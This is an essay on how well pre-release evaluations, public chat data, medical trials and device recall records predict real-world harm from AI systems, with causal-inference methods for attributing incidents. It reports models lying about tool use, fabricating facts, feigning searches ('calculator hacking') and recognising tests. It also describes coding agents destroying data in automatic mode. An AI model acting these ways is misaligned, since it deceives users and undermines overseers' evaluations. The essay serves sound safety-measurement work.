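Nobody appears to have published a comparison of benchmark scores with rates of harm in real use across many companies' models. Three bodies of evidence come closest, but each uses an easier-to-measure substitute for the scores, the harm rates or both.

| Evidence | Predictor | Outcome | Distance from harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deployment simulation | A new model's responses to old conversations | Misbehaviour rate after release | Nobody checked what happened to the users |
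| A medical trial at Oxford | Models' answers alone, exam questions, simulated patients | Whether people using the models answered correctly | None of the participants had to be ill |
| US recalls of AI medical devices | Whether public records show clinical testing | Whether the manufacturer recalled the device | A recall can come before any injury, and some injuries never lead to one |

### Rerunning old conversations with a new model

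OpenAI tests new models on difficult prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compared these tests with a method that uses ordinary conversations.

OpenAI forecasts how often a new model will misbehave by replaying conversations on a large scale. It takes a random sample of conversations that people had with its current model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next response. A grading model with fixed instructions checks these responses for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or lying about using a tool. The share of responses it marks is the forecast. After the release, the same grader checks a sample of the new model's real responses.

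Williams and colleagues applied this to GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The forecasts for the first two models were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered forecasts before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and replaced those forecasts in April, before anyone had looked at the outcomes.

The simplest forecast is whether a misbehaviour will become more or less common. Both methods covered nine kinds of misbehaviour over three releases, giving 27 changes. The real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of them. The resampled conversations predicted the right direction for 12 of these 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts for 7 (54%).

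This gap comes from only five of the 13 changes, where the two methods disagreed. Three involved extremism and two involved violent wrongdoing. The difficult prompts produced no extremist content from any of the models, so they indicated no change each time, which Williams and colleagues counted as a miss. Without extremism, the resampled conversations were right 9 times out of 10 and the difficult prompts 7 times. For the 14 smaller changes, they were right 8 and 9 times respectively, little better than chance.

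The results for violent wrongdoing suggest why difficult prompts can mislead. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, the share of unsafe answers to these prompts rose from 1.8% to 4.1%, while the rate in deployment fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 responses. A model can get worse at handling requests that earlier models failed on while improving on the requests people usually make.

Tests can also mislead because models recognise them. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the records from each group of standard tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This is an advantage of simulation, but recognition probably doesn't explain the misses on difficult prompts, since those prompts also come from real conversations.

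### What the correlation of 0.91 reflects

Simulation also forecasts how often each misbehaviour occurs. Across 60 pairs of a misbehaviour and a release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, which measures errors as ratios, so forecasting 10 when the real rate is 20 is as bad as forecasting 100 when it is 200. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

Much of the correlation comes from lasting differences in how common each kind of misbehaviour is. In GPT-5.4's real use, the grader marked 322 responses per 100,000 for stating as fact something the model's own reasoning had indicated was untrue, but only about 2 per 100,000 for reasoning that mentioned being tested. Anyone who knew that the first kind was always far more common than the second could achieve a high correlation without knowing anything about the new model.

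The published rates for GPT-5.4's 20 categories make it possible to check how much this matters. All three correlations are on the log scale:

- The forecast and real rates for GPT-5.4 have a correlation of 0.88.
- GPT-5.2's real rates and GPT-5.4's real rates have a correlation of 0.87.
- The forecast and real changes from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 have a correlation of about 0.39.

By this measure, copying the old model's rates worked about as well as running the simulation. The correlation between forecast and real changes is a better test because it removes the lasting differences. It rises to about 0.73 without the worst forecast, which suggests that simulation detects real differences between models, but dropping the worst error after seeing it makes any method look better. Both changes are also calculated from GPT-5.2's measured rate, so random error in that rate shifts them in the same direction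 and inflates the correlation.

### Compared with assuming no change

Williams and colleagues had predicted that simulation would beat the assumption that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2. Overall it did not (p = 0.66). They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the real result:

penalty = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of real responses checked, and K is the number of those that the grader marked. A forecast that a misbehaviour will be very rare gets a large penalty if the misbehaviour turns out to be common. The last column below gives simulation's penalty minus the penalty for assuming no change, multiplied by 100,000, so a positive number means simulation did worse.

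| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate per 100,000 | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 | −97 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 | +100 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 | +57 |
| Other 17 categories | | | | +5 |
| **Total** | | | | **+65** |

The result depended on three categories. Simulation forecast the threefold rise in lying about tools almost perfectly, while the no-change assumption missed it. But simulation forecast that fabricated facts would fall by more than half, and they rose by a fifth. The total is also sensitive to small mistakes. The team first entered GPT-5.2's rate for fabricated facts as 74 instead of 268, and p was 0.20 until they corrected the rate.

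Simulation had smaller errors than the no-change assumption in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, and in 3 of the other 9. Williams and colleagues reasonably consider large changes the most important to forecast. But OpenAI can't know which categories will change until after the release, and selecting those that did is bound to put the no-change assumption at a disadvantage.

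Simulation gave a better estimate than difficult prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't count this as confirming their prediction, because they corrected an error in the comparison after seeing the outcomes. The correction made the difficult prompts look better.

### The miss on calculator hacking

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new form of misalignment in the ChatGPT traffic they studied. It is called calculator hacking, and it appeared with GPT-5.1, which used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. They checked retrospectively and found that simulation would have revealed the problem before release.

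The forecast rate of the problem in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast implied that the problem would nearly disappear, but it more than tripled.

To find the source of such errors, the team ran GPT-5.4 on conversations that people had already had with it. Because the model and the conversations now matched real use, any large error had to come from how the simulation generated responses. This source accounted for most of the error for calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main problem was a difference between the simulation's software and ChatGPT's, which they have since fixed. If the simulation had matched ChatGPT perfectly, the largest remaining error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. That is encouraging, but OpenAI would have to forecast another release to show that the fix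 works.

Agents that use tools will remain hard to test even with the right software. A coding agent reads and changes files, and OpenAI can't run an unreleased model on live systems to find its failures. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with its coding agent. At first, a judge comparing a real run with an imitation mistook the imitation for the real one 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5% after the imitating model got the original records, the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only network access. A rate of 50% would mean the judge couldn't tell them apart. Convincing imitations may still give poor forecasts. Williams and colleagues published forecasts for GPT-5.5's use inside OpenAI but not the rates observed afterwards.

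These outcomes are all misbehaviour rates, and some of the categories, such as asking for needless confirmation, would mostly just annoy people. The same grader produces both the forecast and the outcome, so if it consistently mistakes dark humour for hate, the forecast can look accurate while both numbers are wrong. The most serious harms may be too rare to forecast this way. OpenAI says its experiments can't measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages.

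### Forecasts from public conversations

Outsiders can't sample ChatGPT's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had each new model respond to 100,000 WildChat conversations. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on OpenAI's recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

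Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models. The correlation between WildChat rates and real rates was 0.65, again partly because some misbehaviours are always more common than others. So they also ranked the five models within each category, and the average correlation between the WildChat and real rankings was 0.57. How common a misbehaviour is overall can't affect this second figure, which is therefore good evidence that old public conversations contain some information about which model will behave worse.

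The forecasts are rough, however. Sheahan and Carroll needed a margin of about 11-fold in either direction to cover 95% of them. Errors in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools, were about 37 times as large as those in the other categories. WildChat consists mostly of short exchanges, where many kinds of agent failure never occur.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank models from several companies. For 11 models, their ranking almost exactly matched one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates conversations to provoke serious misbehaviour (a correlation of 0.97). The comparison is between two tests and includes no outcomes from real use. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may measure the general quality of a model's behaviour, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence about rare and dangerous failures.

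### When people have to use the answer

Deployment simulation starts from messages that users have already written. But someone who asks a chatbot about symptoms first has to decide which ones to mention, and then what to do with the reply. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested how much these steps matter in a trial with 1,298 adults in the UK.

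Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants imagined that they were the patient, named the conditions they thought relevant, and chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly search engines and the National Health Service website.

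| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The control group did better than the people with chatbots at naming conditions, with odds of success 1.76 times as high. The groups did about equally well at choosing an action.

The gap between the models and their users in naming conditions may be smaller than it looks. An answer counted as correct if it included at least one condition on the doctors' list, so longer answers had more chances to match, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap in choosing an action doesn't have this problem and is much smaller.

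The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, down from 95% when they had the full scenario, a drop of 26 percentage points before participants had to choose. Participants' final answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 points. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of the suggestions were correct. Of the conditions participants finally named, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the suggestions at random.

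### What 30 transcripts showed

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the 1,800 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, some because the model asked.

The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, a model began with a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the participant gave more details. In two others, the model focused on a minor phrase in the message, such as "Saudi Arabia". One model told a participant to call part of a US phone number and, in the same conversation, to call Australia's emergency number. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could suggest. Others steered the conversation away from the model's errors.

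Two people described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain to GPT-4o in very similar words, and the New York Times' *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) printed the replies. GPT-4o told one person to rest in a dark, quiet room and consider painkillers. It told the other, who said "the worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, to go to the emergency room. Bean told the newspaper that very small differences in wording make very big differences. The wording may explain why these two replies differed, but they could also have differed by chance. Sending each message to GPT-4o 100 times would distinguish between the two explanations.

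Reading transcripts also involves judgement. For *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), two experts rated 12 of the trial's conversations. When a model failed to respond, one expert considered it a technical fault and the other considered it "hostile" behaviour.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

Developers often advertise medical models' scores on licensing exams. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 multiple-choice exam questions about the conditions in the scenarios, and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants had done using the same model on the same scenario. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of the people using it answered correctly.

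This shows that a good exam score doesn't guarantee good advice in use, but it is weaker evidence that exam scores can't predict anything. There were only six exam questions about tinnitus and ten about bleeding around the brain, so one more correct answer could raise a model's score by 10 to 17 percentage points, and that much noise hides real correlations. The comparison also tests whether exam scores predict which scenarios will go badly. Predicting which model will do best is a separate question, and three models are too few to answer it.

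Having another model play the patient might make a test more realistic. Bean and colleagues had GPT-4o play someone with no medical knowledge, and ran each scenario ten times with each model tested. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants. They also varied much less than the humans did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or none did.

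The simulated patients' success at choosing an action was only weakly related to that of real people. For GPT-4o, the regression coefficient was 0.33, meaning that when simulated patients did 10 points better on a scenario, real people tended to do about 3 points better. The coefficient was 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, all three coefficients were zero or slightly negative. With ten scenarios per model, the margins of error ran from 0.25 to 0.51, so the trial could have missed a moderate relationship. Even so, a developer who relied on these simulated patients would have greatly overestimated how many people would name a relevant condition.

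The participants in the trial didn't need to be ill, and choosing the wrong action harmed nobody. People in real pain might describe their symptoms more or less carefully than the participants did. They might ask a relative or call a doctor regardless of what the chatbot told them.

### Are newer models any better?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and the models they tested are now far out of date. Newer models may ask better questions and explain their advice more clearly. But published tests of newer products mostly leave out human users, and much of the trouble in this trial arose when people used the models.

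OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, researchers gave it 60 written cases under 16 conditions, for 960 responses. It recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. For example, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. It handled strokes and severe allergic reactions correctly.

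A reply soon questioned how much of this was due to the form of the test. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) ran the 60 basic cases through six leading models in four formats with the same medical information. Some formats used the original structured prompt, while others used a patient's own style of writing or dropped the required answer categories. On one case, changing only the answer format could move a model from 0% to 100% correct. Someone also has to convert a free-text answer into a level of urgency before scoring it, and the reply attributes much of the apparent weakness in natural conversation to that step. If format can change results this much, a failure rate from one format is a poor guide to how often patients will get bad advice.

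A larger trial with human users, registered by Huazhong University of Science and Technology as *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, ended in July 2025 and involved 6,360 people. According to Veeva's listing of the trial, participants were randomly assigned to use the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, with further comparisons to DeepSeek alone and to doctors. The trial could therefore show whether the gap between a model and its users has narrowed, but no results appear to have been published yet.

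### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices have a longer record of what happened after release. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled devices it has authorised, and it also publishes recalls. Most of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which doesn't require companies to test the device on patients first. Researchers can therefore check whether clinically tested devices have fewer recalls.

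*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 devices accounted for 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the recalls, and 43% of all recalls came within a year of clearance. Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% interval 1.6 to 4.7). At that ratio, if manufacturers recalled 3% of devices with reported validation, they would recall about 8% of those without.

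Lee and colleagues adjusted for the year of clearance, the medical specialty and whether the manufacturer was publicly traded. Public companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early, but public companies may also sell more units, giving more users a chance to find a fault. The study didn't measure how much each device was used, so it can't separate these explanations.

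*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices from the same FDA list, so the two studies overlap heavily and don't independently confirm each other. The simple comparison again favoured testing.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
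| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

After adjusting for other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no reported safety problems had a 3.7% chance of being recalled within a year if it had a clinical study and a 4.9% chance if it did not. The intervals around these estimates were very wide, at 1.2% to 12.7% with a study and 1.6% to 16.8% without. The estimates describe one kind of device over one year, while the table covers all devices over different lengths of time, so it is better to compare the ratios. Devices without a study had 3 times the recall rate of devices with one before adjustment, and about 1.3 times after it.

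One likely reason for the drop is the type of device. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of those that are software alone. Hardware can overheat or break, which has little to do with how well the algorithm was tested. If hardware devices were also less likely to have a clinical study, lacking a study would appear to raise the risk of recall more than it does.

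Ren and colleagues don't report how many hardware devices had studies, but their totals show how uneven the split would have to be. Suppose that device type were the only thing affecting recalls. For a group in which a share h of the devices include hardware, the expected recall rate would be:

recall rate = 2.1% + h × (12.1% − 2.1%)

For device type alone to explain the gap, h would have to be 57% for devices without a study, to give 7.8%, and 5% for devices with one, to give 2.6%. A split that extreme seems unlikely, so device type probably explains only part of the gap.

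Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problem reports and safety notices that appeared after a device went on sale, which may have been a mistake that contributed to the drop. Suppose a company skips a clinical study and so misses a fault, users report the fault, and the company recalls the device. Adjusting for the reports would hide part of the harm done by skipping the study, just as adjusting for confirmation requests would hide a benefit of the safer coding agents. The researchers also marked a problem as present if anyone had reported it by August 2024, apparently without checking that the report came before the recall. Some of the notices may have announced the same repair as the recall.

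The statistical model also shrinks small effects towards zero. Ren and colleagues had more than 30 possible predictors and only 43 recalled devices, so they could easily have mistaken chance patterns for real effects. To guard against this, they used a "horseshoe prior", which builds in the assumption that only a few predictors matter and leaves large, clear effects mostly unchanged. Devices that included hardware still had a recall hazard 4.45 times as high as those without it (1.92 to 10.66), but the model could easily have shrunk a moderate benefit from clinical testing.

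The true association therefore probably lies between the raw threefold difference and the adjusted 1.3, and the data can't narrow it much further. Ren and colleagues highlight missing information about clinical studies as a risk factor, with a hazard 1.39 times as high, but the interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52. They counted anything with at least an 80% probability of raising the risk as a risk factor, a fairly low bar when testing more than 30 candidates.

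Even a firm association wouldn't show that testing prevented recalls, because companies that run clinical studies may also write better software and train their customers more carefully. Both studies also recorded only whether a company had tested its device, not how well the device did. A hospital therefore couldn't use either study to judge whether a device that tested at 95% accuracy is less likely to fail than one that tested at 90%. That would require the test results and the number of patients each device had served. For 180 of the 903 devices, Ren and colleagues couldn't even establish whether a clinical study existed.

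## How can case findings and statistics support each other?

Even if a hospital had those figures, they would not show whether a device's low accuracy explained a particular missed tumour, because the scan might have been too blurred for any device to read.

### One set of data, two answers

*Individual Causation with Biased Data* (Musio and Dawid, 2023) shows how much the answers to general and specific causal questions can differ. It uses Nordic data on a Covid vaccine to compare two hypothetical 20-year-old men. Sven is deciding whether to have the vaccine, which would give him about a 3 in 10,000 chance of myocarditis, a heart condition. Anders developed myocarditis after having the vaccine, and the chance that the vaccine caused it is at least 97%.

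Both answers are right, because myocarditis was about 33 times as common with the vaccine as without it but still rare. Someone who knew only about Anders might wrongly tell Sven that the vaccine was very dangerous, and Sven's tiny risk alone might lead someone to wrongly reject a claim from Anders.

The coat case has a similar gap. The replays showed that the old page was necessary for the false promise with a probability of at least 0.87. Suppose the replay rates (15% with an old page, 2% without) hold for all refund conversations, and the assistant retrieves an old page in 4% of them. The overall rate of false promises is then:

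0.04 × 15% + 0.96 × 2% ≈ 2.5%

Deleting every old page would lower the rate of false promises to 2%, preventing only about a fifth of them. The page very probably misled this customer, but most other misled customers had no old page in their conversations.

The lack of an association doesn't prove that a factor is harmless, either. In another of Musio and Dawid's examples, an exposure raises the risk of an outcome from 20% to 80% in one half of the population and lowers it from 80% to 20% in the other half. Most exposed people are in the half that it harms, and the overall rate is 68% among both exposed and unexposed people, so the exposure appears to have no effect. Yet it was necessary for at least 71% of the outcomes among exposed people. An analyst who ignored the two groups would put that figure at 47% or less.

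### What "two thirds of these cases" assumes

Coding agents often ask the user before running a risky command, and some have an automatic mode that skips the question. Suppose a company's logs show 60 losses of data in 20,000 automatic sessions and 20 losses in 20,000 sessions with approval. The risk ratio is 3, and the formula for the probability of necessity gives:

1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67

It is tempting to say that automatic mode caused two thirds of these cases, or 40 of the 60. That conclusion needs several assumptions.

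One is that the sessions with approval show what would have happened in the automatic sessions if users had approved each command. This is false if people switch to automatic mode for larger and riskier jobs. *The Probability of Causation* describes a way to correct for this by combining ordinary records with an experiment. Suppose the company turns automatic mode off for a random sample of all users and finds 14 losses per 10,000 sessions, which would be 56 losses in 40,000 sessions. Users who already approved their commands account for 20 of those, so the other 36 come from users who would have chosen automatic mode. Up to 36 of the 60 losses would therefore have happened anyway, and automatic mode was necessary for at least 24:

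(80 − 56) / 60 = 0.4

The claim has changed from "two thirds" to "at least 40%". The experiment was needed to find the error, and the logs were needed to count the losses among people who chose automatic mode.

Even without confounding, two thirds is only the minimum share of the losses that automatic mode caused. The share is exactly two thirds if automatic mode never prevents a loss, but it might prevent some. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a database to wait for a user's approval could leave the data damaged. If automatic mode prevented 10 of the 20 losses that would have occurred with approval, only 10 of the 60 losses in automatic mode would have happened anyway, and automatic mode caused the other 50 (83%). *The Probability of Causation* warns that researchers can't expect data to settle whether a factor ever prevents the outcome.

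Applying the figure to one user also assumes that the user is typical. Suppose half the sessions in each mode belong to novices.

| | Losses, automatic | Losses, with approval | Minimum share caused by automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 50 | 5 | 90% |
| Experts | 10 | 15 | 0% |
| Average ratio only | 60 | 20 | 67% |

Automatic mode very probably caused a novice's loss, but the comparison gives no reason to think it caused an expert's. *Causality and Association* (2007) notes that an overall risk ratio is almost always a mixture like this, and recommends finding where the individual lies within it. A case investigator can often do that from the records. Knowing about the two groups also raises the overall minimum number of losses caused by automatic mode from 40 to 45 of the 60, even if nobody knows which group a given user is in.

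Counting losses can miss the harm done when a factor only makes a loss happen sooner. *Years of Life Lost due to exposure* gives the example of a person who dies during a study but would have died later in the same study without the exposure. Similarly, automatic mode might make an agent delete a database in the first week of a month instead of the third. A study that counted losses over the whole month would find no difference between the modes, although the user lost two weeks' use of the database.

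Courts face these problems when they treat a risk ratio above 2 as proof that an exposure more likely than not caused a plaintiff's harm. *Epidemiological evidence in law*, a comment on a South Korean smoking case, accepts that inference only if the plaintiff resembles the people in the study and no other evidence points to a different conclusion. It adds that a ratio below 2 doesn't prove the opposite. At a ratio of 1.5, the probability that the exposure caused the harm is at least a third and could be well above a half.

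### Acting before anyone knows the mechanism

Tempest-Walters (2025) argues in *AI Epidemiology* that institutions can act on patterns of AI failure without waiting for anyone to understand the models. The argument draws on the history of smoking research. An advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, 12 years before scientists identified one of the ways smoke damages DNA. Precedents include Austin Bradford Hill, who helped establish the link with smoking, and John Snow, who traced cholera in Victorian London to contaminated water without knowing which germ was responsible.

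Under the proposal, software records each recommendation an AI system makes to a professional, such as a doctor or loan officer, and what the professional then does. A language model scores the recommendation for accuracy and for agreement with the institution's guidelines. If a new recommendation resembles 500 earlier ones that experts overruled, the user gets a warning. Tempest-Walters compares the scores to blood pressure and cholesterol, which predict heart attacks.

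Scores need only predict errors to be useful as a warning, just as insurers need only predict claims to set prices. But if the institution rewrote the system's instructions to raise the recommendations' scores, the scores might improve while the errors stayed the same.

There is also little evidence that the scores predict anything. Tempest-Walters tried the scoring on treatment plans that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a board of specialists wrote for 19 fictional rheumatology patients. On a second run, the scoring model gave the same grade for agreement with guidelines 84% of the time. But it rated the specialists' plans as no better supported by evidence than GPT-3.5's, and slightly less well supported than GPT-4's, apparently because it credited only claims it could find in a single guideline document. Because the patients were fictional, there were no outcomes to check the scores against.

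### The case for requiring a mechanism

Russo and Williamson (2007) defend a stricter standard in *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences*. Williamson (2019) restates it in *Establishing causal claims in medicine* as the claim that establishing a cause normally requires both a correlation that remains after allowing for possible confounders and a mechanism that can account for it. A correlation alone is not enough because it can have many other explanations, such as chance, an unmeasured confounder, or two unrelated trends that rise together.

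Williamson's examples come from the International Agency for Research on Cancer. The largest study of mobile phones linked the heaviest use to certain cancers, as did a large Swedish study. But the agency found only weak evidence of a mechanism and thought chance or bias was the most likely explanation. For aristolochic acid, found in some Chinese herbs, the agency called the evidence "limited" in 2002 but considered the acid an established cause of cancer some years later. Few new patient studies had appeared by then, but the evidence about how the acid causes cancer had become strong.

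*Inferring causation in epidemiology* (2011) describes the opposing "black box" stance, which holds that epidemiologists can and should infer causes without identifying mechanisms. Smoking is the obvious example in its favour. Williamson could reply that the thesis requires evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. By the 1960s, researchers knew that smokers had nine to thirty times the risk of lung cancer and that the risk was higher for heavier smokers. Those findings would be hard to explain without any mechanism. Critics can fairly answer that if strong statistics are enough to show that a mechanism exists, the requirement for evidence of a mechanism adds little.

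Snow's case is also less simple than the proposal suggests. *A Rivalry of Foulness* (Paneth, Vinten-Johansen and colleagues, 1998) quotes the official inquiry into the 1854 epidemic, which found that foul air and foul water often occurred in the same places. A simple association between dirty water and cholera therefore couldn't rule out foul air as the cause. Snow's best evidence came from neighbouring households, which breathed the same air but bought water from different companies. Comparing them removed the confounder without anyone having to see the germ.

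The two sides disagree more about when to call a cause "established" than about what to do. Williamson accepts simple precautions before a cause is established, especially when doing nothing could be harmful. An extra check on suspicious recommendations is one such precaution, but withdrawing a useful medical system would need stronger evidence.

Evidence of a mechanism is also easier to get for AI than it sounds. Williamson counts direct manipulation and simulation among the ways to get it, and neither requires reading a model's weights. The shop's replays without the old page showed how the error got from the document store to the customer. Researchers can't do the same for smoking by rerunning a smoker's life without cigarettes.

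### When the model is replaced

The comparison with epidemiology is weakest on speed of change. The British Doctors Study, which Hill helped launch in 1951, followed 34,439 men for five decades, during which human lungs hardly changed. Tempest-Walters notes that developers update AI models every few weeks or months. A developer could easily replace a model before a one-year study of its harms finished.

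Tempest-Walters proposes pooling records from many models and relying on the pooled patterns until a new model has its own record. That works if the new model fails in the same way as the old ones. Toxicologists have the same problem when they apply results from rats to people, and Williamson argues that they need evidence that the mechanism is similar in both. The chemical d-limonene causes cancer in male rats, but through a protein that only male rats have, so the agency did not conclude that it causes cancer in people. The agency had no suitable human studies of benzo[a]pyrene, but it concluded that the chemical causes cancer in people because the mechanism in animals closely matched the one in humans.

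By the same reasoning, some patterns of AI failure should be more likely than others to persist when the model changes. Out-of-date pages and missing backups are outside the model, so they will probably still cause trouble after an update. A link between long answers and factual errors could disappear with the next version. A new model can also fail in a way that has no earlier cases to pool, as GPT-5.1 did with calculator hacking. Because models are replaced quickly, knowing the mechanisms of failure is more valuable for AI than for medicine, contrary to what the proposal implies.

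Heavy use can partly make up for the short time a model is deployed. In the earlier example, distinguishing 10 from 15 harms per 10,000 risky sessions took about 78,500 sessions with each model. A popular coding agent might reach that number in a day, but a hospital with 50 AI-supported decisions a day would need more than four years and would probably change models several times before then. Overruled recommendations are much more common than injuries, so patterns in them would be detectable sooner. But experts also overrule good advice, and Tempest-Walters acknowledges that the experts' biases could become part of the scores.

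### Using a regression to choose cases

When a company has thousands of products or customers, statistics can help investigators decide which ones to study. *Nested Analysis as a Mixed-Method Strategy for Comparative Research* (Lieberman, 2005) describes this approach for political science. Researchers use statistical results to choose cases, then use what they find in those cases to direct further analysis. Picking a few cases at random is a poor alternative, because three random products out of 1,000 may all be unremarkable.

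Suppose the earlier regression for coding agents predicts 12 data losses at each of two companies, given their models, sessions and mix of work. One has 12 losses and the other has 40. Rohlfing and Starke (2013) explain that researchers usually study well-predicted cases to see how a known cause works, and badly predicted ones to learn what the regression omits. At the company with 40 losses, investigators might discover that several agents share one login, which lets them overwrite each other's work. Seawright (2016), in *The Case for Selecting Cases That Are Deviant or Extreme*, also recommends studying cases with extreme values of the suspected cause, such as the products whose models have the highest and lowest safety scores.

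A company that reports 40 data losses may keep better logs than other companies, so investigators should check how it counts losses before they look for a cause. They should also visit a company that reports 2 losses when the regression predicts 12, because it may have a safeguard worth copying or may not notice when data disappear.

A product can also be an outlier by chance. Among 1,000 products, about 50 will fall outside a 95% range even if the regression is perfect. Investigators who examine one of those 50 will almost always find something odd about it. They should treat the shared login as a hypothesis, record which other companies share logins, and test whether that information improves predictions of future losses.

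Researchers can also start with a case. *What do we learn about case studies from follow-up regression analysis?* notes that most studies combining the two methods begin with a regression, but it also discusses the reverse order. After the coat case, a supplier could check whether shops with undated pages in their stores have more false promises than other shops.

### Tracing every case in the same way

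Political scientists who study rare events, such as ceasefires, sometimes trace every case instead of a chosen few. This avoids picking only cases that happen to fit the theory. It takes a lot of work, but a company could do it for the 60 data losses in automatic mode.

The investigators would write one protocol before opening any records. For each loss, they would find the destructive command and show it, with the conversation that led to it, to ten experienced users. They would mix in commands that did no damage, so that the users couldn't tell which ones had caused losses. If most of the users would have refused the destructive command, the investigators would count automatic mode as probably necessary for that loss.

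Suppose that in 42 of the 60 cases most reviewers refuse the command, in 10 most approve it, and in 8 the records are too incomplete to judge. Automatic mode was probably necessary for between 42 and 50 of the losses, or 70% to 83%. This range is consistent with the minimum of 24 from the logs and the experiment, and it narrows the estimate considerably. If the reviewers had refused only 15 of the commands, the two methods would contradict each other, and the company would know that one of them contained a mistake.

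The tracing is probably biased too, because reviewers in a study may read commands more carefully than busy people who click "approve" all day, so 42 could be too high. The investigators should also apply the protocol to some automatic sessions that ended well. If reviewers would have refused a command in 70% of those too, then automatic sessions often run commands that people would refuse, usually without harm, and the losses must also depend on something else.

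Thirty transcripts from the Oxford medical trial revealed several ways conversations with a chatbot go wrong, but thirty are too few to measure how common each problem is. Tracing every failure gives a much better count of the causes.

### Turning a traced failure into a forecast

Once investigators understand a failure, they can turn it into a test for the next model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that improving models' results on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use, though it gives no figures. To measure this effect, researchers would need to make a forecast that could turn out to be wrong.

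The shop's supplier could start with the old refund page and write a few hundred test conversations in which the assistant retrieves an out-of-date page. The tests would vary the product, the wording and the number of days, because if they all used coats and 60 days, a developer could fix that one mistake and leave the general weakness in place. The supplier should keep some of the conversations secret for the same reason. It would also need a set of ordinary refund questions for which the assistant retrieves only current pages.

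The supplier can turn the test results into a forecast once it knows how common each situation is. With failure rates of 15% and 2%, and old pages in 4% of conversations, the forecast is the 2.5% calculated earlier, or about 126 false promises in 5,000 conversations. After the release, people who haven't seen the forecast would check 5,000 real conversations. A count of 130 would support the test, while 240 would be far too many to explain by chance and would mean that the test had missed a cause or that old pages were more common than estimated from the logs. The supplier could then trace some of the unexpected failures and add what it learned to the next version of the test.

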